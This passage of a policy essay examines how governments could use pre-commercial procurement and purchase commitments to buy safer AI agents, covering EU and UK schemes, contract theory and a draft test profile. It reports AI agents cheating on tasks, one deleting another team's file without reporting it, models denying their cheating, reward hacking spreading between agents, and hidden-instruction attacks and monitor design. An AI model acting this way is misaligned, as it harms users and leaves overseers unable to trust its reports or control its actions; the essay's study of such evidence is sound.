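Of the contractors in the final phase, 86 percent had already put at least part of their solution on the market, compared with 75 percent of phase 2 contractors and 30 percent of phase 1 contractors. Each firm seems to be counted only under the last phase it reached. If the 30 percent covered every firm that started, only about 20 firms would have had a product, but Bos counts 40 products on the market.

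The buyers had made less progress. In six of the 11 projects, they had deployed something that came out of the PCP. In the other five they were still waiting, for reasons including slow standard-setting, unfinished certification and clinical trials.

Bos also reports who won the contracts, counting both running and completed projects. Small and medium-sized firms received 61.5 percent of the money, compared with an average of 29 percent in European public procurement. Bidders from outside the buyers' countries won 33.1 percent of contracts, compared with 1.7 percent on average. But the averages presumably include a lot of building work and routine services, for which local firms have obvious advantages. The EU-funded projects also brought together buyers from several countries and advertised across Europe. The differences are large enough that PCP probably helps small and foreign firms, but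 the figures don't separate the effect of buying in phases from the effect of what was bought.

A more basic problem with the commercialisation figures is that the survey had no control group. The buyers chose the firms they thought most likely to succeed, and some of those firms would have brought a product to market without the contract. Bos reports that the 11 projects cost €37.4 million and that contractors attracted another €171.5 million in venture capital and grants, more than four euros for every euro spent. But 47.5 percent of the small firms with venture backing had received their first round before the PCP began, so investors were evidently willing to back many of these firms without it.

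Of the firms eliminated after the design phase, 30 percent commercialised their solutions, compared with 86 percent of those that reached the field test. Some of that gap probably comes from the extra money and the chance to test the product with real users. The rest comes from the judges picking better firms, and the survey can't separate the two effects. A stronger study would compare firms that narrowly survived an elimination with firms that narrowly missed, but 66 firms across 11 unrelated projects are too few for that.

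The answers may also be biased by who was asking and who was answering. The Commission, which asked the questions, promotes and pays for PCP. The contractors wanted more of it, and their advice, in Bos's summary, included "More PCPs, please!"

### An AI tutor and a file checker

One of the completed projects, IMAILE, bought AI. Public bodies in Sweden, Germany, Finland and Spain ran this PCP for personalised learning software between October 2015 and September 2017. Seven suppliers began and two reached the last phase. Two of the resulting products used AI to analyse how pupils were learning and to encourage them to improve. Bos says pupils were 55 to 75 percent more motivated and successful in learning mathematics, technology and science, and that teachers spent 30 to 40 percent less time on planning and assessment. The figure for pupils is hard to interpret because it combines motivation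 and success.

Bos describes requirements for personalisation and for software that runs on any device, but none for privacy, bias or the accuracy of the AI's judgements about children. IMAILE therefore shows that public buyers can take AI products through a phased competition, but it provides no evidence that a trustworthiness condition changes the product. (At the time of Bos's presentation, the EU was still preparing or tendering a later AI project, AI4Cities, whose aim was to help cities become climate neutral.)

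Four suppliers in IMAILE put their products on the market, although only two had reached the last phase. That is a good result for learning software, but in a PCP for safer AI agents, a supplier eliminated for a dangerous prototype could sell it elsewhere after developing it partly with public money. The buyers could require suppliers to disclose their test results to later customers, but that would make the competition less attractive to enter.

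The intensive care project, THALEA, kept safety approval largely separate from the competition. Five suppliers competed to develop systems that let hospitals monitor high-risk patients remotely, and three delivered systems that the hospitals have used since 2016. One supplier had its system certified as a medical device in 2018, after the PCP ended. As with vaccines, an outside regulator already had a standard for the finished product. Buyers of AI agents would have to do more of the safety assessment within the PCP.

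PREFORMA, which ran from June 2014 to December 2017, is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI safety, though it did not involve AI. National archives, museums and other institutions paid for tools to check whether files in their large digital collections followed the published standards for their formats, since files that don't may become unreadable. Six suppliers started, three reached the last phase, and the project produced working checkers for PDF documents, TIFF images and audiovisual files.

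The suppliers released the checkers as open-source software. Within a year and a half, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded them about 47,000 times. The archives had bought a way to detect bad files instead of trying to persuade Adobe or any camera maker to produce better ones. This cost much less, and the checkers were also useful to institutions that had paid nothing. The comparison with AI is limited because the PDF standard already defines a valid file, whereas a tool for testing agents would have to rely on somebody's judgement about which actions are unacceptable.

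### Other European plans

Some public buyers in the EU are piloting model contractual clauses for AI, which they can copy into an ordinary purchase contract. The clauses draw on the EU's AI Act and cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. With them, buyers don't each have to draft their own terms, and they could include the clauses in the field-test contracts of a pre-commercial procurement. But the clauses mostly describe the supplier's duties. The buyer still has to decide how well the AI must perform, which is the hard part of specifying a safety property.

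The EU also plans to pool public demand for generative AI. A joint order would be worth more to a developer than many small ones, so it could support stricter conditions. EU-funded PCPs have already given 132 public buyers some experience of buying jointly. But joint buyers have to agree on what to require. A health ministry and a city library will worry about different failures, and the easiest compromise is a short list of weak requirements.

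The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers computing time to developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. This push funding comes early enough to influence how a developer trains its model. A safety condition would be unusually easy to check, because outside researchers can download the model and examine it directly. However, users can also retrain an open model, which makes its safeguards unusually easy to remove.

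### Britain's scheme

Britain's Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme is the largest current attempt to buy AI research in this way. Sovereign AI is a government unit that invests in British AI companies much as a venture capital fund would. It consulted suppliers in spring 2026 and proposed a budget of £80 million, contracts of up to £5 million and projects lasting 12 to 24 months, according to the notice reproduced in Stotles' *Request for Information*. The contracts would pay for proof-of-concept demonstrators, not finished products.

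The scheme's budget grew from £100 million at its launch on 31 August to £180 million by December. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives a range of £250,000 to £10 million for each contract, with most expected to be worth £1 million to £3 million. Only start-ups and small or medium-sized firms registered in Britain can apply. They don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, and can ask for payment upfront if they are short of cash.

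*UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) summarises the official guidance. Suppliers must spend at least half of the contract's value on research and development. The technology should be at readiness levels four to eight on a nine-point scale, meaning it is past basic research but may still need testing before full use. Suppliers keep their intellectual property, and the government gets a licence to use the outputs, data and results for public purposes. Winning a contract doesn't guarantee that any department will adopt the product.

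All of this resembles a European PCP, except that companies seem to compete once for a whole contract instead of facing elimination after each phase. Another British programme, DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, is closer to the European approach of paying rivals in parallel. It provides for up to eight identical research contracts for AI tutors, under an exemption from ordinary procurement law.

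### The competition on AI agents

One of Sovereign AI's first four competitions is directly about safety. The government announced it as "agent security and resilience testing", in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. Sovereign AI's own title is "Enabling safe AI agent adoption", which puts more emphasis on adoption.

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes two things that a bidder can offer, separately or together. The first is an evidence-based, preferably automated method for managing the risks of agents, which would help an organisation's head of information security decide about a specific agent in a specific setting. The method must cover cyberattacks and resilience, which presumably includes failures that no attacker causes. The second is a way to reduce an agent's operational risk through the design of the surrounding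 system, monitoring and controls. Sovereign AI prefers solutions that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source frameworks.

Suppose a council wants an agent to answer residents' emails and change their bookings. A tool of the first kind might run the agent on a copy of the council's system, send it emails containing hidden malicious instructions and estimate how often it leaks an address or cancels the wrong booking. A tool of the second kind might prevent the agent from cancelling more than a few bookings an hour without a person's approval. Neither tool would change the underlying model, and both would work on agents from any developer, including one that had refused every safety condition the government proposed.

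It is sensible to focus on a specific agent in a specific setting because, as with the two-dose vaccine vials, much of the danger depends on how people use the product. A model that is harmless in one office can be dangerous in another that has given it access to payments.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC has separately advised organisations to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent unready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The advice leaves open how a security chief can tell whether an organisation is able to do these things, and a successful bid would help to answer this.

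Applicants must join an approved supplier list before submitting a full proposal. The UK government says that three groups assess proposals against published criteria: the Sovereign AI team, the participating departments and independent technical experts. This gives a say to the people who will use the tools and to experts who can tell whether a proposed test measures anything. But Sovereign AI also has a mandate to build successful British companies, which could favour a more marketable tool over a more thorough one when two bids are close.

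The scheme had announced two awards by early December 2026, and neither was for agent security. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite received £3.1 million for defence software and Doubleword received £2 million to make running AI models cheaper. The two awards total less than 3 percent of the budget. The next round opens on 7 December, so it is too early to conclude much from the absence of a safety award.

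The two contracts could still affect safety indirectly. Arondite's software should let the armed forces replace one developer's AI model with another's without rebuilding the underlying systems. A buyer that can switch easily is better able to reject a model that fails a safety test.

Doubleword will give the government access to open models on British computers and help it compare them with closed models hosted abroad. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, lists the points of comparison as performance, cost, speed and energy use. The list omits safety, although the government will be running the models on real work and could count how often they take forbidden actions at little extra cost. The Ministry of Defence could also measure safety in its AI Model Arena, which the UK government describes as a vendor-neutral way to evaluate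 models before buying them.

### Small payments and large developers

Under PCP, the buyer pays after each phase, or even before it, so the developer doesn't have to trust a promise about orders several years away. The developer also gets paid for completing the work even if the model turns out not to be safe enough. A PCP payment therefore buys more effort per pound than an equally large prize that the developer might not win.

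But the payments are too small to persuade any frontier AI developer to retrain its main model. A developer with annual sales of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day. The largest contract that Britain's scheme allows is worth about $13 million, or roughly half a day's sales, and a typical one is worth between one and three and a half hours' sales.

The eligibility rules also suit a policy meant to help local start-ups. Britain's scheme is closed to large companies, and EU-funded PCPs can require suppliers to do most of the work in Europe. These rules exclude most of the developers whose models a safety condition is supposed to change.

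Large suppliers have sometimes taken part in PCPs. The Human Brain Project, a European research programme, used one to obtain supercomputers suited to simulating the brain. Cray and a partnership of IBM and NVIDIA both completed the final phase, and did all their research in Europe. No EU-funded PCP was worth more than €9 million, so the fee can't have been the main attraction. Supercomputing centres are important customers for these suppliers, and further purchases worth €23 million were under way by the time Bos reported.

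Frontier developers may have similar reasons to work with a government on a small project. DSIT (2025) invited frontier AI companies to explore new uses of AI on GOV.UK, the government's main website, including prototypes of AI agents. British departments can also run pro bono pilot competitions for frontier technology, which suppliers would enter only if they valued something other than a fee. On these terms, a government might get a developer to adapt an agent for public use or share test results, but it is much less likely to get the developer to change how it trains all its models.

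A few million pounds means far more to a start-up that builds testing or monitoring tools than to a frontier model developer. Arondite's contract is worth almost £39,000 for each of its 80 employees. A government offering that much can decide what a company works on for a year or more. So PCP seems better suited to buying safety tools than safer frontier models, and Britain's agent competition uses it roughly that way.

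One limit of the tools would be that public tests are easier to cheat, since a developer could train its model on the published tasks until it passed. PREFORMA's checkers spread because anyone could download them, and Sovereign AI prefers open-source frameworks for the same reason. To keep that advantage, the supplier could publish the software and keep the tasks secret, as long as somebody pays to write new tasks whenever the old ones leak.

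A start-up's work under a PCP is also limited by its access to models. It can test an agent's behaviour from outside by giving it tasks and watching what it does, but it needs the developer's agreement to examine how the model was trained or to look at unreleased models. The government would have to obtain that access through its contracts with the developer, and a PCP with a start-up gives it no extra bargaining power in those negotiations.

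The start-up also needs customers once the research contract ends. Buyers in five of the 11 European projects had not deployed anything when the Commission surveyed them. The government could make customers more likely by announcing that, from a certain date, departments will need an approved risk assessment before they deploy an agent. That would create a market for the tools that work and give departments a practical way to turn down an agent that fails.

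## Which safety properties can be written as a requirement

A government can pay for research without knowing exactly what a safe model looks like, but to promise to buy one, it needs a specification. This is the part of a contract that describes what the supplier must deliver.

A department worried that an AI agent will delete files it should keep could write three kinds of requirement. An outcome requirement sets a result, such as the agent deleting a protected file in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. A design requirement specifies how the product works, for example that the agent can move files to a recycling bin but can't empty it. A process requirement governs what the supplier does, for example that before each release the developer has a team try to trick the agent into deleting files and records the results.

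The outcome requirement lets the developer choose the cheapest method, but checking compliance means measuring a rare event. The recycling bin is easy to inspect and protects deleted files even if the model is careless, but it doesn't protect files that the agent overwrites. The process requirement is the easiest to write and also the easiest to meet with no gain in safety, because a developer can run the exercise and file the report without changing anything.

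### What a contract leaves out

Whichever kind it chooses, the department will leave something out. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out what a contractor does about the omissions. In their model a manager runs a facility, such as a prison, under a contract that fixes a price and a basic level of service. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, and neither breaks the contract. The benefit to society, B, and the manager's cost, C, are then

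B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

where c(e) is the money that cost cutting saves, b(e) is the quality it destroys, and β(i) is the value of the improvements after subtracting what they cost to provide.

A private contractor keeps all of the cost saving c(e) and bears none of the quality loss b(e), so it chooses e to maximise c(e) − e, whereas society would want it to maximise c(e) − b(e) − e. Quality improvements pay less well, because the government owes nothing extra until the two sides agree on a new deal. If they split the gain evenly, the contractor gets half of β(i), which is the hold-up problem again. A government employee needs permission to cut costs or improve quality, and so does less of both.

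Hart and colleagues assume that saving an extra dollar never causes more than a dollar of damage. They admit that a contractor could break this assumption, for instance by failing to train prison guards. The assumption also looks doubtful for frontier models. A developer that saves $2 million by skipping checks on an agent's rarest failures could easily cause more than $2 million of harm, mostly to other people.

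Prison contracts give an idea of which parts of quality are hard to write down. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 standards and accredits prisons that meet all 38 mandatory ones and 90 percent of the rest. The food standards cover the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. The standards permit physical force for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, "only as a last resort", and leave the guard to decide when that is. They require 120 hours of training for new guards but cover little about its quality. Most of the 463 are process requirements, which oblige a prison to have a written policy on some subject but largely let it choose what the policy contains.

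ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the immigration service, exploited such gaps. Its contract specified the types of workers it should hire, but the company met those terms while hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It broke the training requirement outright. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

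This is one bad case, and Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence on quality. A Tennessee comparison recorded 214 injuries in a private prison over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 in two public ones. But the state's evaluators rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have counted injuries differently.

A purchase contract can lead an AI developer to neglect safety properties the buyer can't measure. If the contract pays for a low rate of deleted files, the developer has a reason to move engineers to that problem from other work, such as checking whether the agent gives misleading summaries. Hart and colleagues point to related work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, in which a strong incentive to pursue one objective leads the party being paid to neglect others. A larger payment could therefore make the unmeasured part of safety worse.

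Hart and colleagues regard contracting for foreign policy as hopeless, because nobody can list in advance what a foreign ministry will need to do. They are much more optimistic about weapons, because a buyer can set clear performance requirements for them. Similarly, requirements are easier to write for an AI agent that answers one kind of email than for a general-purpose agent, whose tasks are harder to list in advance.

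### Requirements in defence contracts

Even weapons seem to be harder to specify than the theory implies. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that costs had grown by 72 percent in Pentagon weapon programmes that changed their requirements after development began, and by 11 percent in the others. Some of those programmes probably changed their requirements because they were already in trouble, so the changes don't explain the whole gap.

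Officials who fix the requirements at the start can avoid later changes, but the system they receive, sometimes decades later, may already be obsolete. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) blames weak business cases for a "fail slow" approach that has wasted billions of dollars. GAO considers a business case sound when it matches the requirements to the available technology, money and time. It found that leading companies revisit their business cases regularly and invest more as the product progresses.

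Many of these companies start with a minimum viable product, the simplest version that is useful to somebody, and improve it in rounds. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, only one of 19 major defence programmes and four of 23 fast-track programmes had fully adopted this practice. GAO also found that some fast-track programmes had begun with immature technologies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a new capability rose again this year.

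Immature technology is riskier for a supplier under a fixed-price contract. In 1988 the US Navy signed a fixed-price contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. The companies exceeded the price and the weight limit. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown, and the two sides fought over the money in court until 2014. Boeing agreed in 2011 to develop the KC-46 refuelling tanker at a largely fixed price and has since lost more than $7 billion on it, partly because of problems with the cameras that crews use to guide the refuelling boom. The Air Force avoided most of that cost under the contract, but the programme was still delayed.

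An advance market commitment (AMC) for AI models would also have a fixed price, and perhaps a safety target that nobody yet knows how to reach. Unlike Boeing, a developer under an AMC would not have to deliver. If the target proved too hard, the government would probably end up with no supplier rather than one making huge losses.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on whether a buyer should describe what it wants at all. It stud​ies an Air Force research programme for small firms. In the programme's conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for highly specific things, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

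The study compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one, which the European survey of pre-commercial procurement (PCP) couldn't do. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above the cutoff should therefore resemble firms just below it, and later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

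| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | about 17% |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | about 7% |
| Later patent | +8.9 points | about 11% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open award. It did make the firm more likely to win further awards from the same family of research programmes, which the Pentagon regards as a form of lock-in.

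The open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so differences in who applied could explain the results. But Howell and colleagues found that the open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Among the conventional competitions, the less specific ones did more for patenting.

For AI safety, this is evidence against dictating a method, but only weak evidence against demanding a result. The study measures signs of commercial success, not whether the Air Force got the product it needed. If the Air Force needs to replace its silver paint, a conventional competition might still work better. A government that let developers propose anything would probably hear about products that other customers already want, but the purpose of the commitment is to get safety work that the market neglects. A sensible compromise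 is to be strict about the result and leave the method open.

### Candidate requirements, from easier to harder

Protection of the model's weights is probably the easiest safety property to put in a contract. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to copy the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" many developers have already made, which set out how they will respond if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Some of these commitments require a particular security standard at that level. A government could copy such a standard into its contract or write its own design requirements, such as keeping the weights on approved machines and having two people approve any export. An outcome requirement that nobody steals the weights is simple to write, but it is a poor condition for payment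 because a competent thief may leave no trace.

Logs and incident reports are nearly as easy to require. The contract has to define an incident, set a deadline and list what the report must contain. But tying payment to the number of incidents is dangerous. If the private prison in Tennessee simply kept better records of injuries, a contract that rewarded low counts would have penalized it for honest reporting. A buyer should pay for complete reports, regardless of how many incidents they contain.

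A contract can specify resistance to misuse as a score on a fixed test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes tests of how well 54 models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. It measures the chance that one attempt succeeds, which for chemical weapons is 1.4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times against a 1.4 percent chance would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). The requirement therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets and how skilled the attacker is.

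A limit on forbidden actions by agents is harder to write as a requirement, because the buyer has to list the actions and recognise them in a long record of work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It used another AI model to find such cases and treats its results as lower bounds, since that model may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can automatically detect whether the agent used one. This approach suits a contract better because it settles disputes about what happened, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

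A contract can cover only a small part of honesty. It could say that if the logs show the agent broke a rule, and a user asks about it, the agent must admit it in at least 99 percent of cases. Current models would have trouble meeting this requirement. When AISI tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*), and most of the models would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). But an agent that confessed every broken rule could still give a minister a slanted summary of a report. A contract can't cover this in the same way, because the logs don't contain the summary the agent should have written.

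Many supporters of safety conditions care most about alignment in general, but nobody knows how to write it as a requirement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and thinks developers' claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute. A government could require a developer to publish its evidence about alignment. This process requirement is worth having, but the government would be paying for the evidence regardless of what it showed.

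### A draft profile for an office agent

Of these candidates, the rate of forbidden actions is perhaps the most demanding one that a government could put into a purchase commitment today. The table is a draft target product profile for an agent that handles email, files and web research for civil servants. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Product | The whole agent as departments will use it, including the model, its standing instructions, its tools and any monitoring software |
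| Forbidden actions | Deleting or altering a protected record; sending personal data outside the department; using a password or permission that nobody granted for the task; disabling or editing a log |
| Test set | 17,000 different situations, drawn at random from a larger private bank and run once each. In half of them the agent can't finish the task without breaking a rule |
| Threshold | No more than ten runs with a forbidden action |
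| Confidence | An agent whose true rate is one in 1,000 or worse has less than a 5 percent chance of passing |
| Usefulness | The agent completes at least 85 percent of the tasks that have a permitted solution |
| Updates | A change to the model, instructions or tools needs a new pass on a fresh draw. Until then, departments keep the old version and pay for that. Urgent security fixes can go in at once, with a test within 30 days |
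| Attempts | Each developer may make two first attempts a year |

The number of test runs a buyer needs depends on the threshold. A test can only estimate an agent's true rate of forbidden actions. If the limit is one forbidden action in 1,000 runs, then 1,000 runs without one are weak evidence that an agent meets the limit, because an agent with twice the permitted rate would produce the same result about 14 percent of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). To reduce the chance of a clean result to 5 percent for an agent exactly at the limit, the buyer needs to require 2,995 clean runs.

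That test would often fail good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 3,000, a third of the limit, would pass only 37 percent of the time. A test with 17,000 runs and ten permitted failures is just as strict on an agent at the limit but passes the better agent 97 percent of the time. The longer test therefore makes the same purchase commitment worth more than twice as much to a developer with the better agent.

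The situations also have to differ from each other. Suppose an agent works perfectly except in one situation out of every 1,000, where it always deletes the file. To save work, the buyer could reach 17,000 runs by running 340 situations 50 times each, but this test would have a 71 percent chance of missing the fault, and more repeats would not help. If AI writes 17,000 different situations and a person spends 20 minutes checking each, the checking takes about 5,700 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work, which is a small expense for a government promising $500 million.

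Updates are harder to handle. If a developer could retake the test every month, an agent exactly at the limit would have a 45 percent chance of passing at least once in a year by luck, so the profile limits attempts. A good agent can also fail by luck. With a rate of one in 3,000 and monthly updates, it would have a 31 percent chance of failing at least once a year. If a failure stopped all payment, the developer might stop releasing updates, even ones that would make the agent safer. Letting departments keep the version that passed removes most of that problem.

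As in the vaccine AMC, the government could promise never to tighten the threshold. But the test bank would have to keep changing, and a new batch of situations could make the test harder even if the threshold stayed the same. One remedy is to run a fixed reference agent on every batch and keep only the batches on which it scores about the same.

### Where current models would fall

Nobody has run this profile, but Gray Swan's tracker gives some idea of how a threshold would separate current models. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts three behaviors as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another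 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. The scores range from 0.8 percent to 62.8 percent.

| Highest permitted rate | What happens to the models |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | All 20 fail |
| 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra passes at 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol just misses at 1.1% |
| 5% | Four OpenAI models pass, as do Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1% |
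| 10% | Gemini 4 Neon joins them at 8.0%; the older Claude Opus 5 fails at 14.1% |
| 20% | The other Gemini 4 models and at least one open-weight model pass; Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) still fail |

If the government limited cheating to 1 percent of test runs, it might have only one supplier to bargain with. A 20 percent limit would give it plenty of suppliers, but it would be buying agents that cheat in up to a fifth of the runs. A limit of about 5 percent would keep two companies in competition and give Google a target that its best model nearly meets.

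The results are less exact than they look in the table. Gray Swan averages the rates from the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, that model passes if the contract uses the average and fails if it uses the top of the range. That choice can decide who gets paid, so developers will lobby over it as hard as over the limit itself.

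Developers will also lobby over which property a profile covers. A profile based on cheating favours OpenAI and Anthropic, while one based on resistance to hidden malicious instructions in the material an agent reads favours Google, whose newest models are among the strongest on that property.

A rate also can't be interpreted without knowing the test set. Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat, so its rates should be higher than those in ordinary office work. If only one situation in 100 offered such an opportunity, an agent that cheated in a tenth of those situations would just meet a limit of one in 1,000. The draft profile therefore fixes the share of situations that offer an opportunity to cheat as well as the threshold.

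### Passing without becoming safer

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have several ways to raise that score without making the model safer.

A developer could write thousands of its own office situations and train the agent on them until it stopped taking the forbidden actions. The agent might learn to respect the limits of a task, which is what the government wants, or it might learn only to avoid anything that resembles one of the four listed actions. For a buyer, distinguishing these outcomes is a matter of verification, and Cotra argues that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that developers report.

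An agent could comply with the list and still defeat its purpose. For example, it might never delete a protected record but move it to a folder that nobody checks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 6.0 percent of them as reward hacking, 17.2 percent as destructive actions and 43.4 percent as overeagerness, meaning roughly that the agent did more than anyone had asked. People who post complaints are not a random sample of users, and one incident can have several labels. Still, a contract that covered only reward hacking would apparently miss most of what users complain about.

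A rate also counts every forbidden action equally. A developer could meet the threshold by eliminating frequent trivial breaches, such as opening the wrong calendar, without fixing a rare catastrophic one. Harm can also rise while the rate stays level. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI is concerned that stronger models could do more damage when a cheat works. The profile could set a separate limit for severe actions, with no failures permitted. But a limit of one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 clean runs for the same confidence, and nobody is likely to check that many situations by hand.

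The most worrying gap concerns agents that work in teams, because a developer could pass the test without trying to game it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated as well. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

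The draft profile tests one agent at a time, so an agent could pass and still behave far worse in a department that runs 50 copies with a shared record of work. The government could add situations with several agents to the test bank, including some in which another agent has already broken a rule. But it would be guessing how departments will connect their agents in 2029. Weapons buyers have long had the same problem, because they write requirements years before anyone uses the system.

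### Prizes, tools and expert panels

People who propose prizes or AMCs for AI safety have mostly responded to these difficulties by choosing a different product. Delaney warns that people will exploit any large prize with badly written conditions, and thinks the most promising target is hardware that can verify how a data centre uses its chips, because its functions can be specified in technical detail. Other proposals would top up the price that AI developers pay for safety tools, such as software for interpreting models, that meet a published specification. These ideas are still at an early stage. One commenter on the forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that is considering an AMC for AI safety "credits", but doesn't explain what a credit would be.

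Delaney puts AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, between hardware and alignment. A prize could go to whoever uses a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability and a fixed amount of computing power. The requirement would be unusually clear because the tester would train the stronger model to misbehave and so would know which actions the supervisor should catch. However, a supervisor that catches deliberate sabotage by a model built for the test might not catch a model that had gone wrong by accident.

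The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already used the same method in a smaller competition, offering $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. Delaney worries about such prizes because research moves quickly, and a prize for one approach to interpreting models could be irrelevant within a year.

For alignment itself, Delaney suggests basing payment on expert judgement. One version is a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, for whoever convinces a diverse panel of safety researchers that alignment is solved. Delaney doubts that a single prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Annual prizes for the best research would reward those steps, but judging them would take up experts' time, and entrants may learn to write what the judges like.

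A commenter on Delaney's essay would go further and drop the specification altogether. Ten successive juries would look back at each of ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well that year, at a total cost of $1 billion. Later juries would know more about which work had mattered, but a developer deciding how to train a model in 2027 would have very little idea what the juries would reward.

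A panel does let a contract cover qualities that can't be proved in court. In Hart and colleagues' model of incomplete contracts, both the government and the contractor can see the quality of the service, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract can't depend on it. If they agree beforehand to accept a panel's verdict, the contract can depend on the verdict instead. The experts could then mark down an agent that hid records in obscure folders, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

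Giving a panel discretion brings back the hold-up problem. Once a developer has spent the money, the government could press the panel to be strict or appoint stricter members. Developers would expect this and give the promise less weight. A panel on alignment would need a great deal of discretion, whereas the vaccine profile left its assessors little. Many of the people qualified to sit on such a panel work for the developers, used to work for them, or compete with them for funding.

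A government could use both methods and keep the panel's share small. Of the $500 million, it might pay $400 million to developers whose agents pass the fixed test and let a panel divide the other $100 million among them according to how well their agents behave in ways the test doesn't cover. A developer whose agent passed could then count on most of the money, but would still lose some by neglecting everything else.

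## How a buyer can check that the requirement is met

Once a requirement is in the contract, the buyer needs a way to verify whether the delivered product meets it. For an AI agent, the buyer has to establish that it received the same agent that was tested and that the test ran as described. It also needs some reason to believe that an agent that behaves well in the test will behave well in an office.

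### Four ways to check

A buyer can accept the supplier's own declaration, require a report from an auditor whom the supplier pays, send the product to a government laboratory, or monitor it after delivery.

| | Cost | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | Very little beyond the supplier's own testing | None | Days |
| Paid auditor | A fee that the supplier will try to recover in its price | Partial, since the supplier can hire a more lenient auditor next time | Weeks or months, and longer if auditors are scarce |
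| Government laboratory | Permanent staff and computers, mostly at public expense | Independent of the supplier, but perhaps not of ministers who want the product | Depends on the queue |
| Monitoring after delivery | Grows with use | Good if the buyer keeps the logs, poor if the supplier does | Immediate, but only once the agent is at work |

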